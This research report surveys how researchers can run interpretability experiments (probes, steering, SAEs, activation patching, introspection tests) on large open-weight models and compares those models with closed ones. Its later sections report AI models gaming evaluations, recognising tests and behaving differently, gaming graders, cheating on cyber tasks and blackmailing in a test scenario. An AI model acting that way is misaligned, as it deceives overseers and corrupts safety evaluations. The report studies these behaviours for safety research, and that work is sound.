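Hosted fine-tuning services mostly don't give researchers direct access to a model's internals. Tinker's four basic operations are generating text, computing gradients, updating the adapter and saving it. According to Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions*, a researcher can write a custom training objective, but it receives only the data and the log-probabilities that the model gave to each token. Fireworks works the same way. Its servers send the log-probabilities to the researcher's computer, which calculates the loss and returns its gradient with respect to those log-probabilities. The backward pass through the model runs on the company's GPUs.

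Fireworks also supports objectives on pooled hidden states, which combine the vectors of a text into one. That might be enough for a probe that averages over a reply, but not for work on particular tokens.

A group can get round this by training on the hosted service and reading activations elsewhere. Thinking Machines lets users download any checkpoint they have saved, and Huynh (2026) reports in *Tinker Model Pricing*, a blog post from a GPU rental company, that the exported adapters run in vLLM and SGLang. The group then needs its own node, at the $40 an hour assumed throughout this report.

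The adapter should stay separate from the four-bit weights, because rounding after a merge can erase the trained change. In the earlier example, INT4 stores the weight −0.32 as −0.3, with steps of 0.1. If the adapter adds 0.02, the merged weight is −0.28, which rounds back to −0.3.

Providers can also withdraw hosted models during a project. Thinking Machines added Kimi K2 Thinking when it opened Tinker to everyone in December 2025, and retired the model on 12 June 2026. A group that had saved its adapter could still study it with the public weights, but couldn't continue training it on Tinker.

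### What individual experts do

The other way to go beyond the residual stream is to study individual experts. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers, or 14,848 in all, according to *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025). Each layer uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, which allows about 410 trillion combinations per layer. The computation behind one behaviour can therefore run through different experts for different tokens, and studying one expert may reveal only a fraction of it.

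This also leaves less data for each expert. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would process about 3% of them. A set of 10,000 last-token vectors is plenty for a probe on the residual stream, but only about 310 of them would pass through any given expert.

Recording the routing takes little storage. The eight expert numbers for each of the 58 layers fit in 464 bytes per token, compared with 874,000 bytes for the residual stream at every layer. But the router's input is the residual stream midway through a layer, after attention has added its output, so a tool that saves the stream only between layers does not capture that input.

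Researchers have already studied individual experts in a model with more than 400 billion parameters. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1 itself. Earlier research on smaller models had suggested that routers choose experts mostly by the token, regardless of its meaning in context. Olson and colleagues compared the experts that R1 used for the same word in different senses, then examined its routing during DiscoveryWorld, an interactive problem-solving environment. They concluded that R1's routing depends more on meaning than that of earlier MoE models. Their results show which experts receive which tokens, but not what each expert does with them.

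*Mixture of Tunable Experts* also worked on R1, using a modified vLLM that exposed the routers in every layer. The 671 GB of weights just fitted on its eight H100 NVLs, which have 94 GB each.

The most detailed account of what experts compute comes from much smaller models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested whether a single neuron inside an expert could identify one of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a type of code. Neurons in experts did this better than those in dense models, especially when the router used a smaller share of its experts. The method picked the best neuron from every expert in every layer, which favours MoE models because they have more neurons than dense models with the same number of active parameters. However, the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE also beat a dense model of about the same total size.

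They then labelled whole experts by giving a language model the 20 texts where each expert changed the residual stream most and asking for a one-sentence description. A second language model used the description to tell texts that activated the expert from texts that didn't, and for most experts its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was above 0.8. The experts were narrowly specialised. One in OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets, and another completes chemical names such as "glutamine".

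Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 OLMoE experts by writing new sentences that should trigger each one. In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, the router selected it 20% of the time.

The largest model whose experts they labelled has 30 billion parameters. They left out DeepSeek-V3 because of its memory and compute requirements, but expect their findings to hold for it because its routing is similarly sparse. To check this, recording how strongly each expert acts on 10 million tokens would take 5.6 hours at 500 tokens per second and cost $222. Labelling all 14,848 experts would add $156, assuming the same 2,100 tokens per label as for SAE latents, compared with $11,000 for labelling a million latents.

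Researchers can also steer by changing the routing. MASCing trains a small model to predict behaviour from the router scores, uses it to find which experts matter, and adds a fixed amount to those experts' scores. Across seven MoE models, this raised the average success rate against jailbreaks spread over several messages from 52.5% to 83.9%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 4.3%. Against attackers who knew about the defence, the success rate rose from 30.7% to 74.3%. Showing that these particular experts carry out the model's safety behaviour would still require a control like those used for steering vectors, such as a mask of equal strength on unrelated experts.

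### Engineering obstacles and price obstacles

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a tool that saves the attention, feed-forward and whole-layer outputs separately while a model generates text across several GPUs. The tool also supports steering. At each step it saves only the newest token's vectors, and it converts them into each layer's highest-scoring words only after generation ends. It ran on Llama 3.1 70B at about 20 tokens per second.

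The paper's design is more convincing than its measurements. One caption still contains a note to replace dummy values, and the steering results include layer 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers.

The tool's limit of 70 billion parameters probably reflects the researchers' hardware. They had four GPUs with 192 GB in total, and Llama 70B takes about 140 GB in BF16. The captured data would be manageable at DeepSeek-V3's size, since 1,000 tokens would take 0.87 GB for each type of output. The remaining work is engineering, because all five models they tested are dense and an MoE layer needs different code. Patching experts and recording routes is also engineering work. The GPU bill is at most a few hundred dollars, and the engineer's time costs more.

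Cost also limits circuit tracing on a model of this size, because the method needs a trained dictionary at every layer. The dictionary is usually a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a feed-forward network's output from its input. By the earlier estimate, training 61 dictionaries of a million latents would cost $13,000 to $76,000, and the activations for 3 billion tokens would fill 5.2 PB. Dictionaries of 28,672 latents would cost about $300 to train, but if they left 40% of the variance unexplained, as the GPT-4 formula suggests, much of each circuit would be missing.

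## Which groups have done this work, and how others can get access

Most interpretability research uses much smaller models than those covered here. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. Much more capable open models were already available, so they suspect that engineering and infrastructure account for part of the gap.

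*Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether an open model of 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers inject a concept into its activations, an ability Anthropic had reported in its closed models. The model was steered while it read some text, then asked, with the steering removed, whether anyone had injected a concept. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "Yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, although the paper concludes that the model can detect injections. Limited replications on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the largest models tested, showed signs of a similar effect. Nothing in the method prevents its use on a 400-billion-parameter model.

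### The published work

At least one university group has run causal experiments inside Llama 3.1 405B. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used activation patching on pairs of short stories to study how models track what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes her cup contains. In the second version, Carla goes first and pours tea.

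The researchers copied the final token's activations from the second story into the first. In Llama 3 70B, doing this after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Doing it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The middle layers therefore seem to hold the position of the answer (the first drink mentioned), and the model seems to look up the drink itself later.

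They ran the 70-billion-parameter model on two of their own GPUs and the 405-billion-parameter model, in INT8, through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free shared service developed at Northeastern University. Patching one position at each of Llama 405B's 126 layers for 80 story pairs takes about 10,000 runs. At 300 tokens per run and 500 tokens per second, that would take 1.7 hours and cost $67 on a rented node, so the service mostly saved them the work of setting up the model.

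The table lists this study with the other published white-box work on open models of at least 400 billion parameters. A dash means no details are known.

| Group | Type | Model | Method | Hardware | Released besides the write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Company | DeepSeek R1 | Two SAEs, steering | – | SAEs, reasoning dataset, texts that activate each latent |
| Goodfire | Company | Kimi K2 Thinking | SAE, steering | Eight-GPU nodes | – |
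| UK AISI (Read and colleagues) | Government institute | GLM-5 | Steering with unrelated controls | – | – |
| UK AISI (Cooney and colleagues) | Government institute | Models up to 1T, including GLM-5.1 | Lie probes | – | – |
| UK AISI (*vLLM-lens*) | Government institute | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 | Lie probes, timed for speed only | 16 to 20 H100s | The vLLM-Lens plugin |
| FAR.AI (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Non-profit | Nemotron-3 Ultra, Kimi K3 | Sabotage probes | – | FIBS transcripts |
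| Northeastern's Bau lab and collaborators (Prakash and colleagues) | University | Llama 3.1 405B, INT8 | Activation patching | NDIF | Code and data |
| Intel Labs (Olson and colleagues) | Company | DeepSeek-R1 | Analysis of expert routing | – | – |
| TNG (*Mixture of Tunable Experts*) | Company | DeepSeek-R1 | Changing which experts run | Eight H100 NVLs | – |

The nine rows come from six organisations. Goodfire and TNG each modified an inference server, and AISI wrote its own inference server plugin. People who can write that kind of code are probably harder to find than money for GPUs, since most of the experiments would cost no more than a few thousand dollars.

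None of the work in the table was done by an individual working alone. The single-author studies of quantization and probes by Khatri, Duan and Kumar used models of 27 billion parameters or fewer. Someone may well have probed a larger model alone and described it in a forum post that few people read. Probing larger models has become easier now that vLLM-Lens is public.

Outsiders can repeat only some of the work. The Northeastern study is the easiest to repeat, because its code, data and model are public and NDIF users can run it without renting a GPU. FAR.AI's transcripts let another group train probes on Kimi K3, but the weights alone need more memory than eight H200s have. Anyone running R1 can test Goodfire's two SAEs, but can't retrain them the same way without knowing how many tokens Goodfire used. A group with GLM-5 could rebuild AISI's steering study, since the blackmail scenario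 comes from Anthropic's published tests. Goodfire's Kimi K2 Thinking work is the hardest to check, because the company hasn't published the SAE or said which layer it reads.

No other group appears to have repeated any of these studies on the same model. Three organisations have worked on R1, but one studied latents, one studied routing and one changed the routing, so their results don't confirm or contradict each other.

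### How NDIF works

NDIF keeps large models running and lets researchers insert their own code into the computation. They write their experiments on an ordinary laptop using nnsight, the library described earlier.

Suppose NDIF hosted the toy model and a researcher wanted to steer it after layer 1. The researcher's code reads the vector at that point, adds (0, 3, 0, 0), writes the result back and marks the final vector for saving. nnsight records these operations as a graph without running them on the researcher's laptop, then sends the graph to NDIF, whose server runs them as part of the model's computation. When the server processes the token "locked", it changes (1.5, 1, 1, −1) to (1.5, 4, 1, −1) before layer 2 starts. It then returns only the final vector.

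The same nnsight code runs on a local model or, with `remote=True`, on NDIF. A researcher can therefore debug on an 8-billion-parameter model, then change the layer numbers and switch to a large one. nnsight can also check array shapes without computing the arrays' contents, which catches many mistakes before a job reaches NDIF.

The graph can't contain a loop. An experiment that uses a value from layer 40 to change layer 20 needs two runs, because layer 20 has already finished by the time layer 40 produces its value.

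On a conventional supercomputer, each researcher gets whole machines and loads a separate copy of the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that this loading time grows almost in proportion to the model's size. NDIF users skip this step because they share one loaded copy, and a job may last only a fraction of a second, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. For models as large as Llama 405B, the server also splits the weights across several GPUs and gathers the results, so users get complete vectors, whereas a hand-written hook can save only part of one.

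An older service, Petals, spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that Petals and NDIF ran an unmodified model at similar speeds, but NDIF was much faster for interventions. Petals has to send activations to the researcher's machine and back, while NDIF runs the researcher's code alongside the model.

Researchers can reduce the amount of data they download by averaging over the tokens on the server. The residual stream of a 1,000-token text at all 126 layers of Llama 405B takes 4.1 GB. Averaging reduces this to 4.1 MB, and the averages are enough for many probes.

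### What NDIF hosts, and its limits

In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". "Warm" probably means that NDIF has the weights ready but must load them before a job can start. At 1 GB per second, Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 would take over 13 minutes to load.

NDIF's hardware can't keep all of the largest models loaded at once. It has one node of eight H200s and six nodes of four A40s, an older GPU with 48 GB of memory. An A40 node can hold Llama 70B, but only the H200 node can hold a model above 400 billion parameters. Llama 405B in BF16 and R1 in FP8 need about 1,480 GB together, and the H200 node has 1,128 GB, so only one can be loaded at a time. Both would fit in eight-bit formats, but that would leave only about 50 GB for running jobs.

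The node can hold GLM-5.3 in FP8 or the INT4 version of Kimi K2 Thinking, but NDIF's June list includes neither. Kimi K3 is too large for it. R1 fits in FP8 but not in BF16, which gradient experiments may need.

NDIF has been moving towards letting users choose the model. Researchers once had to apply for access to Llama 405B through a pilot programme, which stopped taking applications at the end of 2024 (NDIF, 2025). A second pilot, for loading other models and training checkpoints on request, took applications until 1 October 2025, according to a later NDIF post. By April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertised on-demand deployment, with Llama 405B among its examples. NDIF's *Get Started* links to a status page with the current list of models.

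Researchers should check which version of a model they are getting, and at what precision. The June list gives the base version of Llama 405B, which has had no post-training, whereas Prakash and colleagues used the Instruct version and ran it in INT8. A study of whether an assistant lies or recognises tests needs the Instruct version.

NDIF is free, but its computing resources are open only to education and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. They register through CILogin, which lets people sign in with a university account. Other researchers can use nnsight on their own hardware. People who don't write code can run some experiments in a browser through NDIF's Workbench.

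NDIF queues jobs from different users, and its FAQ gives neither a typical waiting time nor a maximum job size. A few thousand short patching runs fit the service well. Harvesting 3 billion tokens for an SAE would occupy NDIF's only H200 node for more than two days even at Goodfire's speed, so a researcher planning this should talk to the staff first or run the job elsewhere.

NDIF has a modest budget for a national facility. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million award to Northeastern for it. NDIF lists more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or nnsight, but the researchers could have run nnsight locally on small models for many of them.

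### Hosted services and published latents

Commercial interpretability services have been less durable. In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, which it called the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability. Customers could find SAE latents in Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 8B, turn them up or down, and build classifiers from them. Early users included Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception.

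Goodfire deprecated the SAE interface and API in February 2026 and now promotes Silico, a platform for companies that build their own models. The closed service never offered a model above 70 billion parameters for this kind of work, so its closure didn't remove access to the models discussed here. It did cut off studies that relied on its hosted tools, such as the automatic search for latents that produce a requested behaviour.

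The SAEs are still available because Goodfire had also released them for download (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). The downloads are also useful to safety researchers because Goodfire filtered harmful latents out of the hosted version. This removed about 30% of latents for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model, although these figures include dead latents. Researchers studying harmful behaviour had to email the company for the unfiltered set.

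Neuronpedia, a free and open-source platform, is now the closest replacement. It lets users browse latents, test them on new text, steer models and download the underlying data, in a browser or through an API. It hosts over 50 million latents and other vectors, including Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. Its model list includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek-V4, but not Llama 405B or any Kimi or GLM model.

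Neuronpedia's founder, Johnny Lin, has also released the software behind the site. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a tool built on vLLM that can read and change activations at 34 points in a model, including the multiple residual streams that newer designs use. It offers wider access than vLLM-Lens, which has a single access point, so it is worth trying on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Lin, the tool's developer, reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on V4-Flash, and says his team compared the outputs for over 50 models with those of other engines. A companion tool, GPU-sizer, estimates which GPUs a model needs for a given kind of capture.

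Few ready-made activations are available for models this large, probably because they are expensive to store. The main public resource is Goodfire's database of the texts that most strongly activate each R1 latent.

### Compute programmes and rented nodes

Researchers with access to a large model often receive only its text output. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US government supercomputing centre, offers Llama 3.1 405B through a shared service for researchers (ALCF, 2025). Administrators configure the vLLM servers, and users submit prompts and receive replies. Researchers can't get activations from the service, but they can use it to generate transcripts for a study. This could reduce the cost of a lie-probe study, since generating replies accounted for $222 of the $1,400 budget above. A steering study can't save money this way because researchers have to steer the model as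 it generates text.

The National Research Platform, an NSF-supported academic computing network in the US, offers more freedom. It hosts a catalogue of models with limits on simultaneous requests, but it also lets users deploy their own model with vLLM or SGLang, so a researcher could install a capture plugin on the server. For DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.3, the researcher would first have to find out whether the network can provide eight large GPUs in one machine.

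The National AI Research Resource pilot, another US programme, awards computing time competitively. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reports more than 150 awards, in fields from cybersecurity to agriculture. Applicants can use the budgets in earlier sections to estimate how much time to request. The lie-probe study needs about 200 H200-hours, including one repeat after a mistake. The steering study with 19 control vectors needs about 350, and a million-latent SAE on one layer of Kimi K2 needs between 520 and 730 if the group matches Goodfire's speed.

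The other option is charitable funding. Open Philanthropy helped fund the Northeastern study and Neuronpedia, which is also backed by the Long Term Future Fund and Manifund. A researcher outside the US without an American collaborator may find it quicker to ask such a funder for $2,000 and rent a node than to apply for time on a national machine. On a rented node, they can also choose the precision, modify the server or run a long harvest, which a shared service may not allow.

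### Licences and institutional rules

The clearest institutional barrier is NDIF's requirement that users have a US affiliation or collaborator. This restricts who may use the service, not which models they may study. Publicly funded bodies in both the US and the UK work with Chinese open models (NDIF hosts DeepSeek R1, and AISI has published research on GLM-5), so neither country has a blanket ban on such research. Individual universities and agencies may have stricter rules, especially for work on government devices, so researchers should ask before downloading the weights.

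The Kimi K3 License may be a problem for shared services. It contains terms on offering the model as a service, which it defines as giving third parties access to inference or fine-tuning. That definition doesn't obviously cover a group that runs K3 for its own experiments, but it might cover a platform that lets hundreds of outside researchers send jobs to K3, even if the platform charges nothing. The platform's operators would need to settle the question with Moonshot AI before hosting the model.

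## Do these models close the scale gap?

Closing the scale gap could mean that open models are as large as the closed flagships, that they are as capable, or that white-box findings made on them also hold for the closed models. Independent safety researchers need the third. Similar size and capability matter mainly because they give reason to expect findings to carry over, and that reason is weaker for some behaviours than for others.

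### Size and capability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't say whether these open models match theirs in size. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a rough substitute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, publishes estimates for many open models and a few closed ones. The table lists some of these estimates with the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. A dash means there is no public figure.

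| Model | Access | Parameters | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | – | – | 158.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | – | – | 155.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 1T | – | 151.6 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | – | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 1T | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| GLM-5 | Open | 744B | – | 146.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 1T | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Hosted version of a 35B model | 35B | – | 144.9 |
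| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | – | – | 144.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | Open | 671B | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | – | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 117B | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | – | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |

The trillion-parameter open models need a lot of memory, but their training compute was not large. Kimi K2 Thinking has almost nine times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, yet Moonshot seems to have used slightly less compute to train it. GPT-4 took more than three times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, and the speculative figure for GPT-5 is eleven times as much. Mixture-of-experts designs explain part of this, since K2.5 uses only 32 billion parameters per token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion, so it is smaller than K2.5 by total parameters but larger by parameters used per token. Nobody knows yet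 which measure matters for the behaviour under study.

Capability is easier to compare. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier since January by four months on average, or 8 ECI points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects these figures, also reports longer lags on particular skills. The lag was six to seven months on cybersecurity in October 2026, where GLM-5.3 was the leading open model, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

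The British government's estimate is similar. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on 70 narrow cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. UK AISI considers the attack result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and says its findings don't support conclusions about other capabilities. The much larger Kimi K3 did better on the same attack, but NIST, the US standards agency, reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

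The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That estimate could be too high, because people who test open Chinese models on private questions often use third-party hosts, which may run degraded copies.

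Most safety research could tolerate a lag of four to eight months, but white-box researchers often work on older models than the ones in these comparisons because those are the models that have tools. Goodfire's public SAEs are for the original DeepSeek R1. Even the improved R1 of May 2025 scores level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from February 2025, and 16 points below GPT-5.5, which is twice the average gap between open and closed models.

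The table also weakens the argument that a researcher needs a huge model to match a closed one. Qwen 3.5 Flash, with 35 billion parameters, scores the same as Claude Opus 4.1. The match is approximate, since the uncertainty range on each score is about ten points wide. Still, a group that wanted a model roughly as capable as Opus 4.1 could run one on a GPU or two, and would need a reason other than benchmark scores to pay for a model with 744 billion parameters.

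Shared training does not guarantee similar ability either. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran GPT-5, OpenAI's open gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking on the same tests, with scores given as percentages.

| Test | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
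| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real code) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 83.2 |

Moonshot's model was closer to GPT-5 than OpenAI's own open model, gpt-oss, was on four of the five. A researcher who picks gpt-oss because of how it was trained gives up a good deal of capability, at least on coding.

### Behaviours that large open models share with closed ones

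Evaluation gaming is the best candidate for a safety problem that researchers can study on these models but not on small ones. A model games an evaluation when it recognises the test and behaves better because of it. In a March 2026 survey, AISI reported signs of evaluation gaming in GLM-5 on honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The survey led to the GLM-5 steering study.

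AISI's results for Kimi K2.5 were different. The model mentioned being tested in about a quarter of its runs on the blackmail scenario, but it blackmailed at similar rates whether or not it mentioned this. It therefore showed awareness without clear signs of gaming. A model doesn't need a trillion parameters to recognise that it is being tested, since Donnelly and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter Qwen model also did so. GLM-5 adds a case in which the model's behaviour seems to depend on that recognition.

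In 2026, Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, used a version of Anthropic's misalignment test to measure evaluation awareness in several models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at nearly 80%. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 therefore show a good deal of the behaviour that worries people about Claude, which makes them more useful as research subjects.

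The rates don't rise with size. V4-Pro is the largest of the three models, at 1.6 trillion parameters, but has the lowest rate, which Neo Research attributes to weaker reasoning. All the rates may be too low, because they are based on the models' written reasoning and not on their activations. Anthropic's activation oracle suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised a test without saying so, and OpenAI warns that reasoning about graders and oversight may not stay legible in a model's written chain of thought. On an open model, researchers could compare the written rate with the rate a probe detects. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that probes classified existing safety evaluations as tests, but Donnelly and colleagues' probes did no better than chance.

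*Why do models task game* gives some evidence that open and closed models share behaviour. It compared task gaming in the closed Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code. A model games a task when it satisfies a grader or the letter of the task at the expense of what the user wanted. In V4-Pro, the amount of gaming changed with the model's beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success would earn points. If Gemini's gaming changes with the same beliefs, V4-Pro is a good place to look for the internal representation of "someone is checking".

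### The introspection test on Llama 3.1 405B

The most complete attempt to reproduce a closed-model finding in a large open model failed. The original study, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic, tested whether Claude can detect changes to its own activations. Lindsey extracted a vector for a concept, added it to the residual stream at one layer, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. A reply counted as strict introspection if the model said it noticed something, named the concept, did so immediately, and wrote coherent text. The answer had to be immediate because a steered model could otherwise infer the concept from its own odd output.

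Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four conditions in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Other Claude models did worse, and base models scored at or below zero. The ability could come from size and post-training in general, from Anthropic's post-training in particular, or from something specific to the largest Claude models.

An independent researcher tested the general explanation in 2026 on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, the open model closest in size to Opus. The researcher ran it in FP8 on a rented node of eight H100s and used vLLM-Lens to inject vectors for two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps". The injections were at layer 84 of 126 and at five strengths, with 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt framing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies against the four conditions.

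None of the 400 injection trials met the criteria. In 80 control trials with no injection, Llama never claimed to detect a thought. Weak injections left the text coherent, but the concept didn't appear in it. Strong injections made Llama name the concept in text that was otherwise nonsense. This change came at a strength of about 11 for "all caps" and somewhat lower for "love". The researcher tried smaller steps in strength around the change, and also layers 70, 90 and 100, but found no setting where Llama named the concept in coherent text.

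The failure is informative because Llama's nonsense about the right concept shows that the injection reached the model. The sample is large enough to rule out an ability like Opus's at the settings tested. If Llama succeeded 20% of the time at some setting, the chance of seeing no successes in 20 trials there would be about 1%. With a 3% success rate, that chance would be more than half, so Llama could still have a weak version of the ability.

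The researcher tentatively attributes the ability in very large models to Anthropic's post-training, and probably to the Assistant character it gives Claude. Two other results are compatible with this. In *Latent Introspection*, the signs of detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked around layers 60 to 62 and then dropped sharply before the output. Macar and colleagues (2026) found latents that carry evidence of an injection and other latents, called gates, that control whether the evidence reaches the output. Switching off the gates improved detection. Llama might therefore detect the injection without reporting it, while Anthropic's training might have weakened the gates in Claude.

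According to a rival account, "introspection" in open models has nothing to do with the goals of post-training. On this view, adding a vector changes the model's entropy (how spread out its predictions are), which alone can affect how likely it is to answer "yes". Correct guesses about the concept then come from hints elsewhere in the context. The experiments behind this account covered several open models but no Claude model, so they can't show that Claude's 20% has the same cause. Only Anthropic can run the same checks on Claude, which would settle much of the dispute.

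Lederman and Mahowald (2026) also repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open models, with partial success. The models could detect that something was wrong but couldn't identify the concept. This would count as a failure on a test that requires both, so their result and the Llama result can both be right.

The researcher also gave reasons to doubt the Llama result. FP8 rounding might disturb the activations, Anthropic's injection code probably differs from vLLM-Lens, and the experiment used only two concepts, while Lindsey used many. Nobody has checked whether Llama has gate latents like those Macar and colleagues describe. The rounding concern is the cheapest to resolve. Llama 405B in BF16 fits on eight H200s, and generating 480 short replies takes minutes, so a repeat would cost perhaps $100 to $200, mostly for loading and debugging.

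Even a clean repeat would leave the larger problem that Llama 405B is a doubtful match for Opus. It dates from July 2024, before developers routinely used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and its similarity in size to Opus was a guess. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 both score slightly above Opus 4.1 on the ECI, so running the test on them would separate the effect of capability from that of Anthropic's training much better. If both also failed, that would support the post-training explanation, while a pass by either would seriously weaken it.

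### What blocks the inference

Training seems to shape many safety-relevant behaviours more than size or capability does. In an analysis of cyber evaluations, UK AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models showed no clear tendency to cheat more. It concluded that the specifics of training, including alignment training, substantially shape cheating. Evaluation awareness also seems to depend on training. Hua recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of tests during post-training, and that SAE latents related to evaluation activated more often. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports evaluation awareness rates of 1 to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

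Open models can also have quirks that other models don't share. In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on most of the biology benchmarks, but it constantly referred to a "grader", even when there was none. LatchBio had not noticed this in any other model. A team that found the latents behind this behavior would learn something about Moonshot's training, but might wrongly present it as a fact about frontier models in general.

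Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, further complicates the comparison with closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a possible reason why K3 fell behind on difficult software exploits despite strong scores elsewhere. A model that learns to reason by imitating Claude's transcripts may also pick up Claude's remarks about being tested, without whatever process produces them in Claude. The two models would then behave similarly, but studying the imitator wouldn't help a white-box researcher understand the process behind those remarks in Claude. K2.5's tendency to mention tests and blackmail anyway is what one would expect from imitation, though it has other possible explanations.

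Researchers could test how well findings transfer by running the same white-box experiment on a closed flagship model and its open sibling, but no such pair is confirmed above 400 billion parameters. Meta's Muse Spark Open could turn out to belong to one, but only Meta could run the experiment on the closed model. Likewise, only OpenAI could run the same experiment on both gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini.

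Outside groups can run a weaker test with open models alone by checking whether a probe design, steering effect or circuit appears in GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which come from three developers with different training methods. A finding that appears in all three at least isn't specific to one developer's models, and a finding that appears in only one probably won't hold for Claude either. The AISI results suggest that evaluation gaming would fail this test, since GLM-5 showed signs of it and K2.5 did not. Using three models roughly triples the cost, to about $4,200 for the lie-probe study priced earlier. Some of these developers may have trained on the same closed models' outputs, which would make agreement between their models weaker evidence that a finding generalizes.

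Open models are also growing, but this is of limited help to safety researchers. Kimi K3 no longer fits on one node of eight H200s, and each new release needs new probes and steering vectors. A group that keeps up spends its money on rebuilding tools, while one that stays with R1 or Llama 405B falls further behind in scale. Neither group can tell when it has reached the right scale, because it doesn't know the closed models' sizes.

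### Which questions a large open model can answer

Findings about methods transfer best to other models. Researchers can use GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5 to test directly whether a linear probe still works on a mixture-of-experts model, whether unrelated control vectors change behaviour as much as targeted ones, and whether SAE latents keep their meaning at this size. For example, the GLM-5 steering replication's warning about controls is useful even if Opus 4.6 works quite differently inside.

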